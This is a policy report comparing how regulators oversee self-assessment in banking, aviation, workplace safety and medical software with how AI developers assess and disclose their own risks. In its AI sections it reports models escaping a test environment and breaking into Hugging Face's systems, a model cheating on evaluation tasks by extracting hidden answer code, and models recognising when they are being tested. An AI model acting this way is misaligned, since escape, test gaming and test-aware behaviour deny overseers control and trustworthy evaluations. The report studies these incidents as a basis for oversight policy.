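In May 2026 the banking agencies proposed the first major revision of CAMELS since 1996. The proposal would narrow the management component and reduce its influence on the composite rating, according to Debevoise's *What the FFIEC's Proposed Revisions to CAMELS Exam Ratings Mean* (2026). Mondaq's *CAMELS Reform Arrives* reports that banks with strong finances and only weak or moderate concerns about risk management should generally remain eligible for better ratings. The agencies took comments until August 17.

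Supporters want examiners to focus on a bank's financial risks and spend less time on its procedures. Jonathan Gould, who heads one of the agencies, thinks the proposal doesn't go far enough. He said the management score has tended to repeat problems already counted in other components (ABA Banking Journal, 2026).

SVB is a strong counterexample. When examiners finally downgraded its composite to 3, management was the only component rated 3, and the other five were rated 2. If management had counted for less, the composite might have stayed at 2 until the bank failed. The proposal would still allow a 3 for poor risk management that creates a material financial risk, so SVB's examiners could have given one if they had recognised the danger in its bonds, but they didn't recognise it in time. Like the NRC's 2026 changes, the revision gives less weight to weaknesses that haven't yet had serious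 effects.

### Why airline crews report their mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Dulles airport near Washington flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain about six weeks earlier, after misunderstanding the same kind of instruction. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

In 1976 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a national reporting system to pass on such warnings. Crews send reports to NASA, which removes the names and has no power to punish anyone. Someone who reports an accidental violation within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension, as long as the FAA hasn't found another violation by the same person in the previous five years. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

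Airlines later added their own programs. In one, a committee from the airline, the FAA and usually the employees' union reviews each report and decides what needs fixing. In another, airlines routinely analyse data recorded on ordinary flights to find problems such as landing approaches that are too fast. Since 2007 many airlines have pooled this information in a system run by MITRE, a non-profit organisation, which removes details that would identify them. An airline can therefore learn that others are having trouble with the same approach without revealing its own mistakes to competitors or the press.

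Crews' incentives to report errors fit the economic theory of self-reporting unusually well. Many errors are known only to the crew, so the chance of being caught is low, and the FAA has reduced the penalty for those who report accordingly. Honest reports still impose little burden, because most of the errors are over by the time anyone reports them.

Fatal airline accidents in the United States became much rarer over the following decades. Reporting probably helped, but so did better equipment, such as alarms that warn pilots of high ground. Since the whole industry adopted both over the same period, the accident rate doesn't show how much each one helped.

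The reports are hard to use as a basis for tiers because an airline that sends in many may be dangerous, or may just have staff who trust the system. If the FAA inspected airlines more heavily because they had more reports, it would also undermine the leniency that produces good information about hazards, and crews would have a reason to stop reporting.

Pooling the data doesn't ensure that anybody acts on it, either. In January 2025 an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board found in existing records that helicopters and airliners near the airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024. In 85 of these cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet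 vertically. The FAA had the records, but there was no threshold at which it had to change the helicopter routes.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The FAA has always lacked the staff to check every part of a new aircraft itself, so it authorises some of the manufacturers' employees to do such checks on its behalf. Boeing has managed its authorised employees through an internal organisation since 2009. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, an FAA office with a few dozen staff oversaw about 1,500 of them.

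Boeing equipped the MAX with software called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor at a time and could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the tail much further, but FAA engineers didn't fully understand the change. In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the aircraft crashed. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019 after a similar failure. The two accidents killed 346 people.

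An international panel of aviation regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported in October 2019 that the certification documents contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete system. It also found that the FAA had not been involved enough to judge Boeing's work on the software independently, and saw signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on its employees who were acting for the FAA.

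The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published the results of its own inquiry in September 2020. In one simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and considered the result catastrophic. Employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test but didn't tell the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they had perceived undue pressure.

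Braithwaite's model of enforced self-regulation aimed to stop managers from quietly overruling inspectors by making it a crime for the company's compliance director not to report it. At Boeing, the people checking the design depended on the company for pay and promotion, and had no comparable duty backed by the threat of prosecution.

The FAA also had a chance to act between the crashes. In December 2018 its staff estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying with a warning to pilots while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded the fleet three days after the second crash, when most other countries had already done so.

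In 2019, the FAA took back from Boeing the job of issuing the final safety certificate for each new MAX, which is separate from approving the design. In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and set penalties for managers who interfere with them. The FAA also took back final certification of each new 787 in 2022. In January 2024, a panel blew off an almost new MAX in flight after workers had left out the bolts meant to hold it in place. The FAA then limited Boeing's production of the aircraft.

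Boeing has since regained some of its authority. In May 2025 the FAA renewed the company's general authorisation for three years. From September 29, 2025, it let Boeing issue final certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft again, with Boeing and the FAA taking alternate weeks. This approach is cautious, and it could also let the FAA compare the defects each finds, since both carry out the same checks on similar aircraft. The NRC never had the chance to make such a comparison because it dropped its self-assessment plan in 2019.

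### Workplaces excused from routine inspection

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates US workplaces, began its Voluntary Protection Programs in 1982. To reach the top level, called Star, a site normally needs injury rates below its industry's average and must pass an on-site review. OSHA takes Star sites off its list for routine inspections. Each site sends in a self-evaluation every year, and OSHA returns for another review every three to five years. OSHA can still inspect after a complaint, a death or a serious accident.

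This goes further than the Reactor Oversight Process, under which even the best plant receives a baseline inspection. It makes sense for an agency that covers millions of workplaces, because inspecting safe factories leaves less time for dangerous ones. But it works only if OSHA notices when a member stops being safe.

GAO's *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009) found that OSHA had no adequate measure of whether membership in the programs made workplaces safer. The number of member sites had more than doubled, from 1,039 in 2003 to 2,174 in 2008. Some members' injury rates had risen above their industry's average, and some sites had remained members after workers died there. OSHA didn't require its regional offices to record what they had done in response to a death, so its headquarters couldn't reliably check whether the site still qualified.

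Low injury rates among members can't provide that measure, because OSHA selects sites that already have low rates. Small sites can also qualify through luck. Suppose an industry averages 3 injuries a year per 100 workers, and a site with 50 workers has a true rate 50% higher. The expected number of injuries there over three years is 6.75, compared with 4.5 at an average site of the same size. If injuries occur independently, the site still has about a 20% chance of recording four or fewer, which would put it below the industry average. For a site with 500 workers and the same true rate, the chance of recording a below-average rate is well under 1%.

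The rates also come from the employer's own injury log, so a site can improve its record by discouraging workers from reporting injuries. In 2012 GAO warned that bonuses for low injury counts might have this effect. An exemption from inspection gives managers another reason to want a low count and removes one chance to catch a false one.

### Rating software developers

The FDA's Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot tried to move regulation from individual products to the firms that made them. Companies update medical software much more often than machines such as X-ray scanners, and the FDA reviews both under a 1976 law. Under the proposed system, the agency would appraise a developer's general quality and safety practices. A firm that did well would get a shorter review for each new product and then report on how the product performed in use.

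FDA launched the pilot in July 2017 with nine companies. It stopped at nine because a law on government paperwork requires special approval before an agency collects the same information from ten or more parties. FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) explains how this and other legal limits shaped the results.

The FDA first tested the idea on products it had already reviewed, replacing part of the original paperwork with a summary of the company's appraisal. Mulero (2019) reported in *FDA Validates Streamlined Review of SaMD Under PreCert Pilot* that the agency considered the results supportive. The final report was more reserved, finding that reviewers could work with either a bare statement that the firm was certified, which they would accept without question, or a full account of the appraisal. Short summaries were the least useful because they raised more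 questions than they answered.

The agency then tried the approach on new products. It gave each one a normal review and compared the decision with a mock application based on the company's appraisal. To stay within existing law, it used only a route meant for new kinds of low- and moderate-risk devices, which left too few eligible products to test the system. When the FDA approves a device through this route, it also sets conditions for similar devices that any company makes later. Conditions designed for a company that had passed an appraisal would therefore have applied to competitors that hadn't.

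The FDA also had no power to demand information beyond what the law required. Participants volunteered a lot of information, but in different forms that were hard to combine. The agency collected 250 possible indicators and measures and sorted them into nine categories, including complaints, defects, security and rollbacks, in which a firm withdraws a faulty update. It had begun the appraisals without fixed criteria so that it could learn which ones mattered. As a result, the findings weren't specific enough to support a decision about a product.

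The FDA found that indicators of how well a firm's processes worked over time were more informative than its written procedures alone. It also concluded that it couldn't assume a good firm had made a good product. For moderate-risk devices in general, appraising the firm couldn't replace reviewing the device's medical performance and cybersecurity. Even for low-risk devices, the agency needed to do more work before it could identify any for which an appraisal alone would be enough.

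In September 2022 the FDA ended the pilot, calling the approach "not practical to implement under our current statutory and regulatory authorities", and said that a new system would need legislation. Removing the legal obstacles would not have shown whether the pilot's premise, that good development processes produce safe software, was correct. Every product still went through the normal review, so the pilot produced no evidence on whether highly rated firms cause fewer injuries when a regulator checks them less.

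### What triggered action, and was it early enough?

| System | What triggered stronger action | Was it early enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt corrective action | Capital below a fixed ratio | Usually not, since every bank that failed after going through it cost the insurance fund money |
| CAMELS at Silicon Valley Bank | Examiners' judgement | No, the first downgrade came seven months before the failure and enforcement never followed |
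| Airline reporting | Somebody noticing a pattern in the data | Sometimes, but not near Washington in 2025 |
| Boeing's delegated authority | Two crashes | No |
| Voluntary Protection Programs | A death, a complaint or a periodic review | Often unclear, because OSHA kept poor records |
| Pre-Cert | Nothing, as no firm received lighter review | Untested |

In the banking and aviation failures, someone at the regulator had evidence of the danger beforehand. Examiners had criticised SVB's liquidity planning, FAA staff had estimated how many more MAX aircraft might crash, and the near misses over Washington were on record. Nobody was required to act on this evidence. Prompt corrective action did require regulators to act, but it was triggered by a measure that changed too late.

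GAO's proposal for banks would combine the two by requiring a response to an early sign. Because early signs are less reliable than losses or crashes, regulators would sometimes force changes on firms that were in no danger. Those mistakes are easier to justify if the first required step is mild, such as an extra inspection, and the regulator needs stronger evidence before it closes a bank or grounds a fleet.

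## What do AI developers assess for themselves, and who checks it?

The companies that build the most capable AI models choose which dangers to test for, run most of the tests, judge the results and decide whether to release them. California and the European Union require the companies to disclose much of this work, and New York will do so from January 2027. The EU's regulator can also test models itself, but it doesn't have to. In autumn 2026 outside evaluators began working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, on terms agreed with the companies. None of these arrangements makes oversight stricter or lighter according to a developer's safety record.

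### From a threshold to a release

A developer's self-assessment starts with its safety framework, a published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does at each level of risk. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has four thresholds, each describing a capability a model might have.

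| Threshold | What the model could do | What Anthropic plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use them | Keep filters that block dangerous requests, and guard the model against theft |
| New chemical or biological weapons | Replace the rare experts that a well-funded team would otherwise need | Extend the same protections to more kinds of use |
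| Sabotage | Use its access to sensitive systems to make a later catastrophe much more likely | Report on the model's behaviour and how staff monitor it |
| Automated research | Replace all of Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost, or help double the pace of AI progress | Log and analyse all critical development work, among other measures |

Anthropic's staff test what each model can do and how it behaves, sometimes with outside help, and judge how well the safeguards work. Experts at the company then draft a risk report, and colleagues look for gaps in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. After approving the report, they tell the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors. The board and the trust have to give their own approval only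 when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway.

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering all its released models and some it uses only internally. A system card comes out with a particular model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards. At least 200 employees see the unredacted risk report, which went to all staff with regular clearance until July 2026. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. About once a year, an outside firm reviews whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

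The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, shows how much judgement self-assessment can involve. Anthropic's policy then had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. If a model crossed it, the company had to identify the main risks of the model pursuing harmful goals and explain how it had reduced them. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the automated tests that they could no longer show it was below the threshold. Anthropic relied largely on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools.

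Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but acknowledged in its policy change log that reaching this conclusion required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than the previous one. This was a sensible response to an uncertain result, but the company's own staff were still judging whether its product had reached a point that would bring the company more obligations. By contrast, a nuclear operator counting reactor shutdowns follows a formula, and an on-site inspector can see whether the reactor is running.

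The thresholds depend on a model's capability, not on the developer's safety record. Two companies with equally capable models reach the same threshold, even if one has had several serious accidents and the other none. This is tiering by hazard, as in the US workplace rule on dangerous chemicals.

### How a company can move its own thresholds

Anthropic rewrote its policy on February 24, 2026. In the previous edition, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), it publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks acceptable. It now commits to delaying a model in only two cases. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model past the automated research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has made a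 strong case for its safety, and Anthropic hasn't yet matched their precautions. It says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases.

Anthropic's post *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) says the company rewrote its policy partly because its tests had turned out to be more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such trials take so long that more capable models are available by the time they end. Anthropic added that governments had moved slowly and that some of the safeguards it might need were beyond any single company. It cited a RAND report that described the highest level of security against theft as "currently not possible".

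The argument for this is that if Anthropic stopped while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The argument is coherent, but it means the promise to delay has little force when it is most needed. Several companies release models of similar capability within months of each other, so Anthropic may seldom have clear evidence of a lead. Even if it did, the commitment would lapse once Anthropic no longer believed the lead was significant.

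GovAI thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to maintain commitments it wouldn't follow. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Both points have merit. A promise that the company would have abandoned under pressure was worth less than it seemed, but outsiders had no way to know that while the promise was in force.

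The automated research threshold also changed repeatedly.

| Date | How Anthropic defined or revised the threshold |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Separated two levels: automating entry-level research, and dramatically speeding up AI progress |
| February 2026 | Replaced them with a threshold that included compressing two years of AI progress into one |
| April 2026 | Specified that progress in AI capabilities had to double, and that doubling researchers' productivity wasn't enough |
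| July 2026 | Excluded cases where AI tools greatly speed up research but the overall pace of progress stays constant or slows |

Doubling the pace of progress is a demanding test because progress multiplies. In Anthropic's example, a normal year might bring three times as much computing power and a threefold improvement in algorithms, together equivalent to a 9-fold increase in scale. Achieving two such years of progress in one would mean an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). The February change came two weeks after Anthropic described how hard it was becoming to rule out the entry-level threshold.

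That timing doesn't show that Anthropic moved the threshold to avoid crossing it. The new policy deals with sabotage under a separate threshold, so the risk reports still cover the risks the old one was meant to expose. Anthropic also explained that it made the July change because there may be no acceleration to worry about if other factors keep slowing progress as much as AI speeds it up.

But a higher automated research threshold also postpones the point at which external review becomes compulsory. Anthropic must get an external review of a risk report only if the report covers a model past that threshold and leaves out information that a reader would need to judge the risk. The company decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, and its executives, board or trust decide whether the omissions are that serious. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to ask for a review at any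 time, and Anthropic has commissioned several that were not required.

An earlier change is harder to defend as a model for regulation. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had completed some tests three days after its three-month deadline. Its new policy extended the interval to six months, on the grounds that rushing made the tests worse. This may have been an improvement, but at a nuclear plant a late safety test could have become an inspection finding. The NRC also relaxed several of its thresholds in 2026, but its commissioners voted on the changes and published their disagreements, and no plant could change the thresholds for itself. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company publishes each new version with a list of changes, so outsiders can at least follow the revisions.

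### What the law requires

The laws leave most of the assessment with the developer and add duties to disclose it.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| What the developer assesses | Catastrophic risk, under its own framework | Catastrophic risk, under its own framework | Risks to the public across the EU from its most capable models |
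| Who receives the results | The public and the state's Office of Emergency Services | The public and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Outside verification | No required audit | No required audit | The AI Office can demand documents and test the model |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice, depending on the harm |
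| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's *SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework, follow it and review it every year. They must also publish a report with each new model and regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. An analysis of the bill (California Legislature, 2025) also lists stronger protection for employees who report safety violations.

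SB 53 resembles Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, because a company that breaks its own published rules breaks the law. But no California agency has to approve the rules or later changes to them, so a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. If it changes the rules significantly, it has to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Anthropic could have made its February revision under this law by publishing it with an explanation.

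SB 53's definition of an incident is also narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and deaths or injuries caused by a stolen model or by loss of control over one. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Because nobody is known to have been hurt, an attack like that would have to fit the clause on deception to count. The state may therefore not hear about some of the near misses that would be most useful as warnings.

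New York's law requires much the same disclosures but gives companies less time to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 goes further on verification by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. An early draft of California's SB 53 also required annual audits, starting in 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill.

Two other California bills addressed who oversees the auditors. In its 2025 form, SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. Because this defence would have been valuable, developers would have been tempted to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and let the public report misconduct by auditors. Neither bill was law at the end of 2025.

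The EU has the strongest powers. Its AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, one that could cause serious harm across the EU. The developer must test the model, reduce the risk, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to meet these requirements. Companies that sign it send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model, and must usually use independent outside evaluators. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Code, while Meta refused.

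Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, test a model itself or through independent experts, and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. No law in the United States gives a regulator all these powers over AI models. But the AI Office has no duty to use its powers on a schedule, so it might never test the models of a developer whose paperwork looks sound. A reactor, by contrast, gets a baseline inspection even if nobody suspects a problem.

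California's first major case over the safety of AI agents relies on older laws. On November 16, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the Unfair Competition Law, claims that can apply to any kind of business. Bonta alleged that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping, and that the attack was one of 80 known incidents. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds that the state accuses the company of deceiving the public about safety. OpenAI replied that it had investigated openly and published detailed reports, some of them independent. No court has yet tested these claims.

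### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord is voluntary, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangers such as hacking, to have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and to hire an independent external auditor. A committee of the company's board reviews compliance. The company appoints all of these reviewers, including the external auditor.

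The accord had no dates at first. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials and the companies agreed on some dates at a meeting on December 3.

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce how they will put the internal controls in place |
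| January 31, 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls, and aim to have the board committee meet |

These dates make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word. But outsiders learn little from the fact that a company has an auditor unless they can read the auditor's findings. A company that misses a date faces embarrassment rather than a fine. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported in September that the White House was considering making the framework binding. A federal task force announced on October 4 is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the start of February.

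### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests whether models deceive their developers, adds that much of the danger depends on how a company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which an evaluator can't see by testing the model alone. Apollo is paid to evaluate models and stood to gain from more of this work, but the attack supports its argument.

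Anthropic promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same promise on September 12. The two companies have carried out that promise differently.

Anthropic's first evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group and that Anthropic was paying for the work. A letter from a group of evaluators had argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR, a non-profit organisation that tests advanced models, had started to receive employee-like access and would publish its results. METR is more independent than Accenture,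 which remains one of the evaluators.

OpenAI announced four pilots on November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Evaluator | What it examines |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and the systems that monitor models |
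| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training |

The evaluators have less access than a normal employee. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo's team can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, and no evaluator can read the company's internal messages. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that conversations with employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI answered that no standards for this kind of work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the programme fell short of Altman's promise. He noted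 that OpenAI presented the programme as part of its commitments under the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge.

Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, also limit what it can publish. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits as an essential part of the agreement. Without that right, readers might assume that a subject left out of a report had raised no concerns.

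These evaluators have shorter and less secure access than the NRC's resident inspectors. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project. The NRC's inspectors stay for years and have a legal right of access that the operator can't end by declining to renew a contract. Evaluators who hope for a second contract may also hesitate to publish harsh findings about the company that would award it.

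METR can set its own priorities, but only within one training run and the access it has agreed with OpenAI. NRC staff were also concerned about scope in 2018, when they wanted to choose half the equipment that a plant would examine in its self-assessment. Transluce's task is the closest to an NRC inspection of a corrective action program, because Transluce checks whether the company's own tests find what they should. This check is valuable, but inspectors can approve a company's system shortly before it turns out to have failed, as happened at Davis-Besse.

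### Does a developer's safety record change how closely anyone watches it?

California, New York and the EU set their tiers by hazard and size. California and New York decide which companies to cover by revenue and the computing power used to train their models, while the EU mainly uses computing power. No law or voluntary arrangement described here moves a developer to a stricter or lighter tier because of its safety record.

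Some rules come close to basing oversight on a developer's safety record. New York sets a higher fine for a company's later violations, but those violations don't trigger more inspection. The EU's Code lets a company do without outside evaluators if its new model is at least as safe as one that has already been through a full assessment. This exemption depends on how the two models compare, so a developer with a history of misleading regulators could qualify. The AI Office could decide to test a model because its developer had a bad record, but no published threshold would require it to.

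A serious incident attracts attention. After the Hugging Face attack, METR investigated, California sued OpenAI, and OpenAI let in evaluators. METR also began investigating Anthropic, whose models had escaped from tests and entered other organisations' systems. Bonk (2026), in *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, reports that California wants a court to order monitoring and secure testing at OpenAI and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation. If the state wins, OpenAI will face closer oversight because of its record, but only after a lawsuit that could take years.

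OpenAI complained that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified. A nuclear operator with the same complaint could compare its results with the NRC's published thresholds to see whether it was being treated the same as other plants. No such thresholds exist for AI developers, so neither OpenAI nor the state can point to a standard that would settle whether OpenAI was singled out.

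## Can AI developers' safety data be compared?

AI developers' safety data can't yet be compared well enough to rank the developers. Companies choose their own tests and change them often, and they have no agreed unit for the amount of work their models do. Even when one evaluator tested one model, the results differed more than twentyfold depending on how the evaluator treated cheating. The NRC's count of reactor shutdowns has a shared definition, a measure of exposure, fixed thresholds, outside checks and about a hundred similar reactors to show what is normal, and AI developers' data falls short on all five.

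### One model, three results

The best-known measure of what AI models can do comes from METR, the non-profit that also works inside Anthropic and OpenAI. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. To estimate this, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and gives the model the same tasks. If a model completes nearly all the tasks that take people one hour, half of those that take four hours and few of those that take 16, its time horizon is about four hours.

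In June 2026 METR used its software tasks to try to measure OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways.

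| How METR counted attempts that involved cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

A model's success rate can depend heavily on how cheating is counted. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two without cheating, fails two and cheats on six. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if those six attempts are excluded and 80% if cheating counts as success.

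Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do, and leaving such attempts out removed all the data for several of METR's most informative long tasks. METR considered none of the three results robust. It still judged that Sol wasn't far ahead of other models, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend.

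Sol's rank also depends on the method, and could be below Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview or far above it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, so few tasks can separate the strongest models. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, another Anthropic model, had an interval of 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) noted in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

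METR changed its test in November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new version adds much longer tasks and some that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models designed new AI tests, none of which METR's staff found useful. Such tasks are closer to real research, but their scores depend on who marks them. Scores on the new tasks also can't be compared with earlier results unless METR runs older models on the same tasks.

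Even a perfectly accurate time horizon would measure a model's capability, not its developer's safety record. Sol's cheating rate is more relevant to safety, but METR thinks it depends partly on the wording of the task and the surrounding instructions. Two developers' cheating rates are therefore comparable only if someone tests both models with the same instructions and looks equally hard for cheating.

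### Models that recognise a test

An AI model, unlike a pump, may behave better if it recognises a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from ordinary use. The researchers, from LASR Labs and the UK's AI Security Institute, collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from ordinary use, and asked each model up to five questions about each one, such as whether the conversation served a real need. Each transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

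They then calculated how often a randomly chosen test would score higher than a randomly chosen ordinary conversation, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition would give 1. The 12 models' results ranged from 0.76, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models each did better than their predecessors.

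This shows that models can recognise many tests when asked, but not that they think about whether they are being tested without being prompted, or that they change their behaviour as a result. There is some evidence that they do think about it unprompted. Li and colleagues cite an Anthropic report in which the share of cases where Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked that it was being tested rose from 20% to 80% over its training. Counting such remarks gives only a minimum for how often a model recognises a test, because it can do so without mentioning it.

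The measurements are hard to compare. Using the same questions for every model, instead of the best ones for each, lowered some scores by up to 0.08, while only 0.13 separated the best model from the worst. The scores also depended on which model took part in the ordinary conversations. Every model judged those involving Claude Opus 4.5 to be the least like tests. Li and colleagues concluded that such choices can matter more than the differences between the models.

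Different kinds of test for evaluation awareness also give inconsistent results. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports eight experiments on 37 open models, in which only 1 of 15 correlations between the tests was statistically significant. A developer could therefore choose the test on which its model seems least aware of being tested. Developers already use different measures in their reports, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026). Some look for signs of recognition inside the model, and others look at what it writes or does.

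A regulator can't simply adjust safety results for how often a model recognises that it is being tested. If one developer's model recognises 90% of its safety tests and another's recognises 60%, equally clean results are weaker evidence that the first model is safe, but nobody knows how much weaker.

### What developers publish about their tests

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than 5% in about half the cases. The benchmarks cover all kinds of ability, so these figures don't show how reliable safety tests are in particular.

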